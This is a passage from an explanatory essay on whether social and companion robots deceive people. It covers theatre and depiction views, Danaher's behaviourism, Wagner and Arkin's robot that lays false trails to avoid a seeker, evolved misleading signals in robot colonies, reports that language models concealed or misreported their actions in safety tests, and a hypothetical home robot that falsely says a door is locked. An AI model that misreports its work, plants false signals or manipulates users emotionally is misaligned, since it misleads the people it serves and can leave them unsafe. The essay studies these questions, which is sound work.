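The two tests work better together. Under the combined test, a robot deceives a user if its makers included a feature because people would read feelings into it, the user takes that feature at face value, and its supplier could have foreseen that a user like her would do so. This covers the toy that tells a four-year-old it loves her, and Paro when it is held by a woman with advanced dementia who thinks it is fond of her. It excludes the vacuum cleaner, the cloud, and Paro when it is held by the engineer who built it.

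That claim is narrower than Sharkey and Sharkey's, because it makes whether a robot is deceptive depend on who is using it. But it still makes deception a present problem if even a modest number of children and patients take these features literally. It also doesn't require evidence that anyone intended to deceive them.

### Degrees instead of yes or no

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, grade deception on a scale instead of drawing a single line. A machine's grade depends on how its looks, movement or speech present it, not on what users attribute to it unprompted. It may be presented as humanlike, as having agency (acting independently towards a goal) or as having selfhood, which includes emotions and a lasting identity.

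- At Level 0 the machine claims none of these. A silent robot vacuum cleaner belongs here even if its owner has given it a name.

- At Level 1 it has humanlike features but makes clear that it is only a machine. Babel and colleagues want this to be the standard for most applications.

- At Level 2 it talks as though it had aims of its own, and does not correct people who read more into this. An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" is an example. They would allow this only for a strong reason, such as helping children to learn, and they note that somebody must then decide when to tell the child, as with Santa Claus.

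- At Level 3 it claims emotions, desires or a continuing self. They would permit this only in rare cases, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until human help arrives.

A single sentence can move a machine several levels up the scale. If the vacuum cleaner says "I love to vacuum!", it goes from Level 0 to Level 3, because it has used human speech, called itself "I" and claimed to love something. If it adds that it was joking and that a robot cannot really love things, it drops to Level 1. By this reasoning, the four-year-old's toy is at Level 3, and a recorded disclaimer would bring it down to Level 1.

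The higher levels may have more influence on people. Babel and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, tried to sway people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one condition it cited its computer vision system. In another it said that it would be happy if the person used its guess. Babel and colleagues place this second appeal close to Level 3, and it was significantly more influential. However, the stakes were low, and people may have been humouring the robot.

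The scale is a workshop draft and is still inconsistent in places. Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act, but they also count designers who give a machine humanlike features without considering the consequences. Paro, a robot seal, is hard to place because it looks nothing like a human, but they hold that even a machine that can't speak claims humanlikeness if its movements are meant to communicate emotion. If Paro's cry counts as a claim to feel something, Paro belongs at Level 3 with Replika, a chatbot that tells its users it loves and misses them.

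A larger difficulty is that the scale measures how much a machine claims, not how far it misleads anyone. An adult may laugh at a Level 3 vacuum cleaner, while the four-year-old may go on believing that her toy loves her even after it has recited its disclaimer. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that such reminders prevent attachment. So the levels describe design in more detail but leave open which users will be misled by it.

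They also barely cover misplaced trust in a robot's competence. A robot childminder that reminded everyone hourly that it is only a machine would be at Level 1, but the parents might still go out for the evening believing that it could keep a child safe around scissors.

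## Why some say that most robot behaviour is performance and not deception

Some philosophers and psychologists think that most robot behaviour is performance and not deception. When a woman strokes Paro, the robotic seal, and tells it about her morning, she may be doing something much closer to what an audience does at a puppet theatre than to making a mistake. This view differs from those of both the sceptics and the critics of robot companions, who assume that a person who takes a robot's affection for real has made a mistake, and argue about how many people make it and who is to blame.

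Some members of this group say she is playing a part instead, while others say she is responding to Paro without believing anything in particular about it. Danaher allows that someone who believes a robot's affection is real might be right.

### What the charge assumes

Coeckelbergh (2012), in *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, splits the complaint that emotional robots deceive into three claims: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He thinks people ordinarily take the opposite of each claim for granted when they respond to someone's feelings. An owner who suspected her dog of faking its feelings would find it hard to get along with the dog.

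He argues that present robots cannot intend anything because they are not conscious, and that their designers usually just want people to communicate with them easily. He adds that some deliberate illusions are acceptable, since nobody objects to showing young children films in which rabbits talk. He describes such films as intended to deceive. That seems the wrong word for a cartoon, but anyone who thinks so already partly agrees with him that performance is different from deception.

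The claim that a robot's emotions are unreal could mean that they don't come from a living body. Coeckelbergh accepts this but doubts that it matters, because people already respond to artificial characters in films and games. The claim could also mean that the emotions express no inner self. He answers that the inner self is a contested idea even for humans, since Buddhist thinkers do without it and the demand for authentic emotion goes back only to the Romantics. This second answer is less convincing, because a critic of robot pets needn't believe in an inner self. The critic need only believe that a dog feels something when it wags its tail and that Paro, a robot seal, feels nothing when it moves its flippers.

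His reply to the charge of pretending is more radical. He draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of things as people experience them, to reject the sharp distinction between what a robot is and how it appears, on which the charge relies. He sees no obvious reason why an engineer's view of a robot as a machine in the laboratory should take priority over a man's view of it as a companion at home. Even someone who keeps the distinction should ask whether it is relevant to tell the man that his robot is only a machine. It might be relevant if the man had given up human company. Otherwise, the philosopher who corrects him risks being as paternalistic as the care home that gave him the robot for his own good.

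This can't be true of everything about a robot. A tired parent may see a robot as a competent childminder, while the engineer sees a machine that doesn't recognise scissors. The engineer's view clearly has priority because a child could get hurt. Affection may be different, but defenders of emotional robots have to explain why.

Coeckelbergh proposes replacing the standard of authentic emotion with one of appropriate emotion, meaning responses that suit the social setting. A service robot might need little more than a friendly face. He doesn't think most people are ready for this standard, and he advises designers who want the public's trust to avoid provoking complaints about deception for now.

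### A show that designer and user put on together

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, develops the comparison with theatre. He starts from Bruce Tognazzini, a former Apple software designer who compared computer interfaces with stage magic in 1993. In a magic act, the magician does one thing and the spectators see another. Tognazzini thought this was honest as long as the magician claimed no supernatural powers outside the theatre. By the same rule, a company could give a robot a loving character if it did not tell customers that the robot loved them.

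Coeckelbergh finds the rule attractive but thinks it makes the audience too passive. A robot's owner talks to it, names it and decides what its noises mean, so she is performing too. He also doubts that she experiences illusion and reality side by side. Someone playing Pokémon Go, a phone game that places imaginary creatures in real streets, has a single experience when crossing the road to catch one.

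He would therefore stop talking about deception and ask whether a performance succeeds, and for whom. If everyone knew it was a show, it needn't matter that some people found it unconvincing. He agrees there is a problem if somebody claimed that the machine had emotions. The ethical questions are then about particular people, for example whether it is good for a young child to take part in a story of friendship with a robot, or for an old person with limited cognitive abilities to take part in a performance of care. Designers are responsible for the roles they make possible, and users share responsibility for how the show goes, although neither fully controls it.

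Treating robot behaviour as performance lets critics fault a robot without first proving that anyone holds a false belief. The Irish nursing home resident whose attachment to a robot pet disrupted her day was a hard case for the sceptic, but Coeckelbergh can say that the performance was bad for her.

Treating robot behaviour as performance does not fully settle the dispute over deception. A buyer who reads Casio's claim that Moflin has emotions needs to know whether the claim is part of the performance or a description of the product. It is hard to tell her without using the distinction between performance and fact that the performance view was meant to avoid.

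People can also know they are at a show and still be wrong about what they are seeing. Coeckelbergh mentions the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton, as a forerunner of today's robots. Its audiences knew they had come to an exhibition, but not that a human chess player was hiding inside.

### Responding without believing

Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, regard anthropomorphism as a basic mechanism of interaction, not a conclusion that people reach. They therefore object to critics such as Turkle, who assume that someone who responds warmly to a robot has wrongly concluded that it has feelings. According to Danaher, they think emotional expressions exist to help two parties coordinate. A smile, for example, invites someone closer, and she can accept or decline without first working out what is behind it. Whether the smile is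 "true" depends on how well it helps the two of them get along. On this account, a robot's human-like cues need not involve any false belief.

Some research fits the view that most robot behaviour is performance. In several studies, people of all ages placed social robots somewhere between alive and not alive, and some called them "alive enough". It is hard to say that people hold a false belief about whether a robot is alive if they haven't made up their minds. People also tend to respond socially to an object that coordinates its movements with theirs, even if it looks nothing like a human. A very human-looking robot that moves wrongly tends to put them off.

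Prescott, who directs a company that develops companion robots, gives a simpler example. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes. Viewers saw characters with motives, though they knew they were watching shapes. Prescott calls this suspension of disbelief and argues that people can likewise have a genuine emotional response to a robot while knowing it is a machine.

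But a response that doesn't require a false belief may still lead to one. Heider and Simmel's viewers watched a short film, whereas a widower might spend every evening for two years with a robot that turns towards his voice, and gradually come to think it is glad he is home.

Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, whose work Danaher discusses, start from much the same psychology but reach the opposite conclusion, that the automatic response is a reason for concern. If human-like features make people respond before they think, people have less chance to be careful, and a company can exploit this. Such exploitation could count as deception under Danaher's definition even if nobody formed a false belief, but not under Carson's.

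### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people who know a robot is a machine still interact with it as if it were an actual agent because they treat it as a depiction of one. They compare the robot to an actor playing a character in a film. A viewer can fear for the character without thinking that the actor is in danger. In the same way, an owner can tell the robot pet Moflin that it has been good today and then put it on to charge.

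If this is correct, nobody has deceived an owner who says her robot is happy. She is talking about a character, roughly as a theatregoer is when he says that Hamlet is unhappy.

In *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, one of about thirty commentaries published with the paper, Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that the paper makes both a philosophical claim, that robots are only depictions of agents, and a psychological claim, that people think of them as depictions. Only the psychological claim helps against the charge of deception, because a depiction can still fool someone who doesn't recognise it as one. For example, a visitor who asks a waxwork museum guard for directions has been fooled, even though the waxwork is only a depiction.

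The psychological claim is also hard to test by asking people. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, suspects that people may struggle to notice whether they are treating a robot as a depiction, so their reports may be incomplete or wrong. An owner who correctly says "I know it's only a robot" could still be wrong about how she is treating it. A defender of the depiction theory may have to attribute make-believe to owners who have never noticed it, just as Sparrow attributed a false belief to owners who denied having one.

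Other commentators thought ordinary anthropomorphism was enough to explain how people behave with robots. *Who's there?* goes further than Clark and Fischer and argues that all social interaction, including between humans, involves depicting social roles. If so, depicting a carer would not by itself distinguish a robot from a nurse.

### Ethical behaviourism

Danaher doesn't need the user to be playing along. His view, ethical behaviourism, implies that someone who believes in a robot's affection could have good grounds for doing so. The argument goes roughly like this:

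1. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so we have to judge them mainly by behaviour.

2. Other evidence, such as what a body is made of or whether it contains a brain, should not outweigh behaviour that is complete and consistent.

3. So if a robot behaves completely and consistently as though it cares about someone, she has good grounds, for ethical purposes, to treat the care as genuine.

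4. A robot's show of affection is therefore not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot.

To support the first premise, Danaher points out that he knows he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can only go by what he does. To support the second, he compares a whimpering dog with a whimpering robot. If everything else the robot did supported the whimper, he thinks only an unjustified loyalty to biology would lead us to dismiss it. He also mentions people who lack much of the usual brain tissue because of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, yet behave much like anyone else. We take their feelings seriously, and he finds it hard to see why we should stop if one of them turned out to have no brain tissue at all, though he accepts that such a person may be impossible.

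Danaher's conclusion is about evidence. He doesn't claim that feelings are nothing more than behaviour, or that any present robot has them. Unlike Damiano and Dumouchel, he also thinks that a claim that a robot feels something can be true or false, however useful the belief is.

Much depends on what counts as complete and consistent behaviour. Completeness is how much of the relevant behaviour the robot shows. To judge whether a robot with eyes can see, Danaher would check whether it can describe what someone is wearing and whether its gaze follows that person around the room. Consistency is whether the behaviours fit together. A false friend who is affectionate one day and harmful the next fails this test.

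A robot's signals of affection are misleading if they are inconsistent, but incomplete signals may just reflect a simpler capacity than a human has. Signals can also mislead by concealing something. For example, a robot's gaze might be genuine and still help conceal a camera.

Paro can do very little to show that it cares, so by these tests its affection is very incomplete. Danaher can therefore deny that Paro deceived a patient who is certain it loves her, but he has to accept that she is mistaken, because her certainty goes beyond her evidence.

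He defends the second premise partly on grounds of caution, saying we should err on the side of recognising duties to too many beings. That gives us a reason not to kick a robot that whimpers, but little reason to let a lonely man believe that a robot loves him, since he is the one who loses if the belief is false.

The reason a robot whimpers also matters. A dog's whimper is good evidence of pain partly because no company chose the sound to make people pick the dog up. When a company has chosen a robot's whimper for its effect on listeners, that choice explains the sound whether or not the robot feels anything. Adding more behaviour chosen in the same way doesn't strengthen the evidence. This is probably the most serious difficulty for ethical behaviourism, and it is worse for robots that run on language models, which learn from human writing how people talk about their feelings. Danaher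 could reply that breeders also selected dogs for their appeal, and we still believe a whimpering dog. But we have reasons to believe the dog that don't depend on its appeal, including how closely its nervous system resembles ours, and Danaher's second premise gives such reasons little weight.

### People who do not know there is a show

Comparisons with theatre and film work best for people who can tell the character from the machine. A patient with advanced dementia who thinks the robot seal Paro is alive is not suspending disbelief, and it would be odd to hold her responsible for her part in the performance.

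Young children are a less clear case because they are good at pretending. A four-year-old can decide that her teddy bear is hungry and feed it, but she started that game and can end it. When a toy tells her it loves her, she hasn't started the game and may not realise that it is one. Adults can also fail to recognise the pretence, especially with a kind of product they have never owned.

Coeckelbergh accepts that some users cannot tell that a robot's behaviour is a performance, and says that most people would allow well-meant deception of very young children or people with cognitive impairments if it improved their well-being. That may be a good defence of the robot seal Paro, but it justifies deceiving people rather than showing that nobody is deceived.

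Damiano and Dumouchel's account doesn't require users to know they are watching a performance, so it can also cover those who don't. It fits the Swedish dementia homes too, where residents who took a robot pet for a real animal did not necessarily treat it differently. But those residents still held a false belief, even if they didn't need it to treat the robot as they did.

### Friends and characters

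Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, challenges the comparison with performance even for adults who understand it. Coggins reconstructs "the performance account" from the work of Danaher, Coeckelbergh and others. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday behaviour with acting. A waiter smiles at a customer he dislikes, and friends tell white lies and pretend to listen. We can't see what our friends really feel, but we call them friends anyway. According to the performance account, we may therefore call a robot a friend if it keeps up the same behaviour, without expressing a false belief.

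Coggins replies that Goffman never thought people were always on stage. Waiters have breaks, and people stop performing when they make friends. The paper's example is a gay man who lets his office think he is straight because he experienced discrimination in an earlier job. He eventually tells a colleague he has come to trust. He can't keep up the act while telling her, and by dropping it he invites her to become a friend. Coggins argues that all friendships require both people to tell each other something honest about their lives, though usually with less at stake. A robot can play a friend and produce sentences about a difficult past, but those sentences are always fiction because it has experienced nothing, so it has no life to talk about when it stops performing.

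The requirement may be too strict. Many people call a dog a friend, though it tells them nothing about its past. The argument also assumes that robots have no experiences, whereas Danaher thinks behaviour is the best evidence we have on that question. But most people in this debate would grant the assumption for present robots, and Coggins then has a good reply to the point about white lies, which is that a friend who sometimes lies has also told us true things about herself, while a robot has not.

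Coggins also says that someone who confides in a robot as she would in a friend is harmed even if the robot passes nothing on, because she makes herself vulnerable and gets only an imitation of care in return. This seems right if she thinks the robot cares. But some people may confide in a robot because it is a machine and won't judge them, much as others write in a diary, and it is hard to see how the robot has wronged them.

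### How each view treats better robots

Suppose a company improves the toy that says "I love you" when a four-year-old hugs it. The new version detects when she falls, comes to her, and asks the next day whether her knee still hurts.

The sceptic sees the old toy as harmless and the new one as a small step towards Ava. On this view, the toy would deceive the girl only if it started working out what she believed and choosing its words to mislead her, so progress in robotics could create the problem.

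Turkle would probably say that the problem already existed and the company has made it worse. The new toy is more convincing but feels no more than the old one did, and only real feeling would remove her objection. Coggins would see little change, since a stored record of a sore knee is not a memory of anything the toy has lived through.

In Danaher's view, the company has made the toy's affection more complete. If the toy also never acts against the girl's interests, it has become more consistent, and there is less reason to call its words misleading. Coeckelbergh would call it a better performance but still ask whether it was good for her.

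Better robots may also make the depiction theory harder to apply. Malle and Zhao judge its two claims separately for the present and the future, and the claims could fail at different times. A robot might one day become a real agent and no longer be only a depiction. Or people might stop thinking of robots as depictions even though they still were, and the theory could then no longer be used to answer the charge of deception.

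Turkle and Danaher could agree about everything the girl's new toy did and still disagree about whether it deceived her. Turkle would want the manufacturer to stop the toy from saying that it loves her, while Danaher would let it keep saying so but would want the company to make sure that nothing else the toy did contradicted it.

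## Whether the robot itself must be able to deceive

Turkle and Danaher disagree about what the toy's "I love you" is worth, but neither thinks the toy is trying to fool the girl. The sceptic takes this to show that the toy is not a case of robot deception, because her model of a deceptive robot is Ava, who herself sets out to fool Caleb.

Most other people in the debate don't require the robot itself to be able to deceive, because they either ask only whether someone is left with a false belief or count a company's intention to deceive. The robot itself must be able to deceive only if deception requires an intention and the maker's intention doesn't count. It is hard to think of a good reason to accept both claims.

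People who fear robots like Ava and people who dismiss that fear both tend to assume they know whether a robot could itself deceive, so the question is still worth asking. Engineers have already built some of what a robot would need to deceive.

### What a deceiver has to represent

Isaac and Bridewell's account of ulterior motives, which Danaher adapted, began with the question of what a machine would need in order to tell that someone was deceiving it. Their example in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (2014) is a conversation at an office water cooler. Jones mentions that Smith is about to become a vice-president, and Pratt replies that this is what Smith gets for flattering the boss. Jones believes that Smith earned the promotion, so he has to decide what to make of Pratt's remark.

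Pratt may be mistaken. He may be lying, because he wants Jones to resent Smith. He may not care whether the remark is true and just want to sound well informed. Or he may be paltering, if Smith did flatter the boss but Pratt knows that this isn't why Smith got the job. Pratt's words are the same in every case, but Jones should respond differently to each. Evidence might change Pratt's mind if he is mistaken, but would be wasted on him if he doesn't care. If he is lying, Jones needs to work out what Pratt wants.

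A machine in Jones's position would therefore need to represent what Pratt believes, doesn't know, and wants, as well as the norm of truthfulness. Isaac and Bridewell treat this norm as a goal that the machine attributes to every speaker by default, but that another goal can override. Any goal that overrides it counts as an ulterior motive, even if the speaker is open about it. Their framework represented these states but left most of the work of inferring them for later, so it was some distance from a working lie detector.

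*Reasoning About Deceit* (Bridewell and Isaac, 2018) describes a speaker as having a ranked list of standing norms, which includes being truthful, polite, brief and relevant. A car salesman deceives when he puts selling the car above telling the truth. His ulterior motive is to sell the car, though an intention to deceive can also be an ulterior motive.

In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Bridewell said that a robot would need to be able to represent three things to deceive people or recognise deception: other people's beliefs and goals, ulterior motives, and the standing norms that those motives override. The list did not include consciousness. Isaac said in the same interview that a robot with some component that performs the relevant function, such as assessing whether an action is right, would be as safe or as scary as a lying human.

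They think robots should have these capacities. Isaac's most persuasive example is a murderer who asks a robot where his intended victim is. The robot could send him the wrong way if it can lie, but otherwise it can only stay silent. Isaac also reads *2001* as a story about a machine that nobody had taught to deceive. HAL has orders to keep the mission's purpose from the crew, cannot find a harmless way to do so, and kills them.

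Their everyday examples fit the theory less well. Isaac wants robots that can compliment a colleague's haircut. But politeness is one of the standing norms, so a robot that praises a bad haircut to be polite has no ulterior motive and isn't deceiving anyone in the strict sense. (In the interview, Isaac uses the word more loosely, for any act meant to misdirect.) To tell white lies, a robot only needs to rank tact above accuracy, which is much less demanding than having an ulterior motive. Isaac adds that such lies would lead people to see robots as more like themselves, which he considers a benefit and Turkle would consider the harm.

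### A robot that lays a false trail

Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, came closer to building a robot that deceives. In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), they imagine a valuable military robot on a base that is about to fall to the enemy. The robot has to hide and make enemy soldiers look for it somewhere else. They borrow a definition of deception from biology, a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, so they don't claim that the robot intends anything.

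Their program first works out whether deception would benefit the robot. It starts with a table that scores the outcome of each combination of actions by the robot and the other party, and computes two numbers from it. Interdependence measures how much the robot's result depends on the other party's choice, and correspondence measures how far the two parties' interests agree. Correspondence is 1 in their example of full cooperation and −1 in their example of pure competition. When they checked the method against familiar situations, they counted a situation as warranting deception if interdependence was above 0.49 and correspondence was below −0.33.

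A purely competitive game passes this test, and so does the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. A situation of mutual trust, such as lending money to a friend, fails it because the parties' interests are too close. "Warranted" here means only that a false signal could benefit the sender, so a burglar's situation would also pass.

In a simulation with 1,000 random payoff tables, 191 met the conditions. Deceiving only in those cases raised the deceiver's average payoff significantly, though this was under the assumption that the deception would work all or most of the time.

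Hide-and-seek supplies the main example. There are three corridors, the robot hides in one, and the seeker can search only one. Suppose the robot hides on the left. Wagner and Arkin set the payoffs, somewhat arbitrarily, at plus or minus 10:

| Seeker searches | Hider's payoff | Seeker's true payoff | Seeker's payoff as the hider needs it to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Centre | +10 | −10 | +10 |
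| Right | +10 | −10 | +10 |

The program gets the last column by subtracting 20 from the seeker's payoff for the search that would find the robot and adding 20 to the payoffs for the other searches. It then needs a signal that will make the seeker believe these are the payoffs.

For each false signal on a list, such as heat, noise or tracks in a particular corridor, the program predicts what the seeker would conclude. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probable each hiding place is given the traces found. If heat, noise and tracks all point to the right-hand corridor, the model gives a 93% probability that the robot is there and about 3.5% for each of the other two corridors. The program multiplies the seeker's payoffs by these probabilities and picks the signal whose result is closest to the target table.

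This works only if the program has some information about the seeker, because a seeker with no microphone can't hear a noise. Wagner and Arkin tested this in simulation with eight types of seeker, one for each combination of camera, microphone and infrared sensor. The hider could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, and the seeker always answered honestly. The hider escaped 78% of the time with no questions and 95% of the time with three.

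They then tried the idea on two real robots, small wheeled Rovios with webcams. Coloured markers stood along the paths to three hiding places. The hider first drove to each place ten times to learn which markers it usually knocked over on the way. In each trial it set off as if towards one place, knocked over the markers that went with it, and then turned and hid in another. The seeker looked at the fallen markers and searched the place they suggested. The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials, the 75% success rate that people usually quote.

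### How much the hider could do

The 75% success rate is not far above chance. A seeker that chose among three places at random would miss two times in three, so a hider that did not try to deceive it would escape about 13 times in 20 on average. In roughly 30% of such experiments, it would escape 15 or more times by luck.

The details of the trials are better evidence. The hider laid the false trail as planned in 13 trials and escaped every time. In the other seven, it produced the wrong pattern of markers and failed to escape in five. That result would happen by chance about once in 200 attempts. So the false trail worked when the robot managed to lay it, but the seeker was programmed to assume the markers were accurate. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that success in this kind of experiment may show only that the victim was weak.

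Under the earlier test, a robot that intends to deceive must represent what someone else believes, have a goal that would be helped by the other being wrong, and choose its signal for that reason. The hider does all three in a crude way. It represents the seeker's beliefs as a handful of probabilities about what the seeker will conclude, and it uses them to select its signal. A sceptic who says that this is still not an intention needs to say what is missing.

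She has several good candidates. The hider has no stake in staying hidden, since somebody else set its payoffs. If that person had made being found worth +10 to the hider, the same program would not have laid a false trail. The hider also plays each round from scratch, so it couldn't change its methods if the seeker stopped falling for the markers. And it has no norm of truthfulness for its goal to override. On Isaac and Bridewell's account, its motive is not ulterior, because nobody playing hide-and-seek expects an honest trail. For the same reason, Danaher would have trouble finding a broken expectation.

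The victim was also another robot, not a person. Wagner and Arkin say that predicting how information will affect someone's beliefs is an open problem, and arguably the hardest part of deceiving another person. A soldier who finds muddy tracks may suspect that the robot left them on purpose. The robot would then have to allow for this suspicion, the soldier might anticipate that, and so on with no obvious end.

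The press ignored most of these limits. Arkin, in *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, recalls that *Time* named the work one of the 50 best inventions of 2010, while another article said the researchers "may have made a terrible, terrible mistake". He suspects that people's reactions depend on where they imagine the robot being used. The Office of Naval Research paid for the work, and few people object to misleading an enemy in war. But he also mentions using deception to calm someone who panics during a rescue and to manage patients with dementia.

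In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), Arkin lists three further demonstrations by his group: misdirection through changes in behaviour, pretending to be stronger than one is, and deception that benefits the deceived. The last fits poorly with a definition on which deception tends to benefit the communicator. Arkin doesn't say whether robots should have such abilities. He says researchers have no guidelines on the subject, but the British principles had been online for years by then.

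### Misleading signals that nobody wrote

Wagner and Arkin wrote the procedure that produced the false trail. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues had already shown, in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), that robots can produce misleading signals that no one programmed.

Researchers put robots in colonies of ten, with food to find and poison to avoid. They gave each robot a light that the others could see, but didn't specify what the light should mean. A robot's "genome", a set of inherited values, determined how it responded to what it sensed. Robots that foraged well, or whose colonies did, passed their genomes on to the next generation.

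Floreano and colleagues varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically similar, and whether selection favoured successful colonies or successful individuals. In simulation, they repeated each treatment 20 times and compared the performance of 100 colonies over the last 50 generations. They also ran experiments with real robots.

Useful signals evolved readily when the robots were similar and each colony succeeded or failed as a group. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved misleading signals, and their colonies found less food or met more poison as a result. Wagner and Arkin summarize this as robots signalling that they were near food when they were not. Such a signal benefits the robot because lighting up beside food attracts competitors to it, and lighting up somewhere else draws them away.

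None of these robots needed any idea of what the others believed. The misleading signal spread because genomes that produced it did better, as happened with the peppered moth's dark colouring. Wagner and Arkin's hider was closer to Ava in one respect, since it at least modelled its victim. But these robots, like Ava and unlike the hider, misled others without being told to.

### The objection that people set it up

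Sharkey and Sharkey think roboticists speak carelessly when they call such machines deceptive. In Arkin's case, they say, the programmers hand-coded the deceptive behaviour and so were responsible for it. In Floreano's case, people chose the situation, designed the evolutionary process and wrote the objective function, which scores how well a robot is doing.

They are nearly right about hide-and-seek, because people supplied the goal, the procedure and the kinds of false signal. The hiding robot learned only which markers it tended to knock over.

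With Floreano's robots, "people set it up" could mean that people are responsible for what happened or that the robots did not deceive. A school that ranks its pupils against each other gives them a reason to cheat and may deserve some of the blame when they do, but the pupils still did the cheating. The robots, unlike the pupils, can't share the blame, but that doesn't make the misleading signal the researchers' own.

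Sharkey and Sharkey can't easily deny that the robots deceived one another, because they accept that the moth deceives birds. Natural selection shaped the moth's colour, and a selection process that people designed shaped the robots' signals. If outside shaping stops a signal from being the robot's own deception, the same should be true of the moth's colour. Their point works better as a claim about responsibility, which is how they introduce it. Read that way, it applies to learned behaviour as well as programmed behaviour, because whoever trains and sells a robot could have tested it first.

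Learning does affect what the people involved could foresee. A programmer who writes a routine for laying false trails knows what it will do, while someone who only writes a scoring rule may be surprised by the results, at least the first time. But since 2007, anyone who trains robots to compete and lets them signal to each other should have expected that the signals might mislead.

### Robots that run on language models

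Neither experiment produced a robot that could hold a conversation. In 2017 Isaac thought that making robots even a little more socially adept was "a long long way in the future". He was too cautious about speech, because some companion robots and toys now get their sentences from a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust with further training.

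A good language model at least appears to have what Isaac and Bridewell asked for. If told about a salesman who praises a car's wheels to distract a buyer from its engine, it can usually explain what the buyer will think and what the salesman wants. Developers also train models to be truthful and polite, which gives them something like standing norms. It is much less certain that a model has anything that amounts to a motive of its own that could override those norms, since it could describe the salesman's motive without having one itself.

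Safety researchers have reported that some language models gave false accounts of what they had done, or concealed it, in tests designed to find out whether they would. These tests were typically text-based, and in many of them the testers had supplied the goal that the deception served. The results are a good reason to test a robot that uses a similar model, but they can't replace that test, because the robot's manufacturer may have chosen a smaller model, limited what it can say, or given it no memory from one day to the next. A robot can also mislead people in ways that a text-based test doesn't cover, such as through where it looks and where it goes.

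Suppose a woman is about to leave the house and her companion robot says, "Don't go yet, I get lonely." At least four things could explain this:

- The model produced a sentence that people often write in such situations, and nothing more lies behind it.

- The company instructed the model to keep owners talking, perhaps because owners who talk more keep paying their subscriptions.

- Training rewarded replies that kept people talking, and appeals to loneliness turned out to work. Nobody at the company asked for them.

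- The robot has some goal of its own that her leaving would frustrate, and it chose the sentence because it predicted that she would believe it.

Like Jones at the water cooler, the woman can't tell from the words which explanation is right. Only the last explanation would make the robot a deceiver in the way that Ava is. If the company's instruction is the explanation, Danaher's Cyrano question applies, because the robot would be serving someone else's end. Accidental reward in training resembles what happened to Floreano's robots. The sceptic would probably choose imitation, and she may well be right about many remarks of this kind, but she should then also explain why a company is selling a robot that tells people it is lonely.

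### An experiment that could show it

Loneliness is a poor subject for an experiment because there is no agreed way to check whether the robot is lonely. It would be better to look for external state deception, where the robot misleads someone about a fact that others can verify.

Suppose a home robot has the job of checking every evening that the back door is locked. One night it reports that the door is locked, but its movement log shows that it never left the living room. This might be a fault, or the model might have produced the usual sentence without any connection to what the robot had done. To show that the robot was deceiving its owner for an end of its own, experimenters would have to establish several further things, using the robot as sold and without giving it a reason to mislead anyone:

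1. The robot has the correct information. Asked where it has been that evening, when nothing depends on the answer, it says that it stayed in the living room.

2. The false report depends on what the owner can find out. The robot makes it when she is upstairs in bed and not when she is standing beside the door. Wagner and Arkin varied the seeker's sensors for a similar reason.

3. The false report serves some end. If the robot seems to be avoiding the trip to the door, the false reports should stop when its charging station is next to the door.

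4. The robot changes its method when the old one fails. If the owner stops trusting its spoken reports, it might drive into the hall and back without checking anything. The hide-and-seek robot could not have adapted like this.

5. The end is not simply one that somebody gave it. The experimenters would need to see the company's instructions and know what the training rewarded, and then change these to see whether the behaviour changed too.

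They would also need enough trials to rule out luck, which 20 would probably not do.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, and people will disagree about what would meet it. Perhaps the company penalised the robot in training for using too much battery power. Saving power would then be the company's goal, and the robot would lie about the door to achieve it, although the company never wanted the lie. A sceptic could reasonably say that this robot has no goal of its own. A critic could reply that an employee who lies to meet her employer's targets is still a liar.

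If the standard is that no person may have had any part in giving the robot its goals, no experiment could meet it, because somebody has trained or programmed every robot. Ava wouldn't meet it either, since her maker designed both her and her confinement. A sceptic who still counts Ava as a genuine deceiver must therefore accept that a goal can belong to a robot even if people's decisions produced it. Then the remaining differences between Ava and the robot in the living room are how flexibly each pursues its goal and how well it models the person it is misleading, and those are matters of evidence.

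Neither Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot nor Floreano's robots would pass all five tests, and nobody had them at home. If a home robot passed the first four tests but failed the fifth, a strict sceptic would not accept that the robot itself was the deceiver. Its owner would still have gone to sleep with the back door unlocked because of what it told her, and she could complain to the company.

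## Whether people are taken in by present robots

Mistakes about companion robots are harder to discover than the mistake about the unlocked back door, which the owner could have found by going downstairs. Sharkey and Sharkey think people come to believe that robots feel and care, while the sceptic thinks hardly anyone is fooled in a way that matters. They disagree partly about facts, so studying people who use robots should show which view is closer to the truth.

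Researchers have run such studies, but many of them measured something other than belief.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Someone who seems to be taken in by a robot may be doing any of these:

- She may believe that the robot is alive, as some residents of the Swedish dementia homes did.

- She may believe that it has feelings, while knowing perfectly well that it is a machine. This was Caleb's mistake about Ava.

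- She may overrate its competence, like the parents who go out for the evening and leave a robot in charge of a child.

- She may only be acting as if one of these things were true. People who thank a robot vacuum cleaner are usually doing this.

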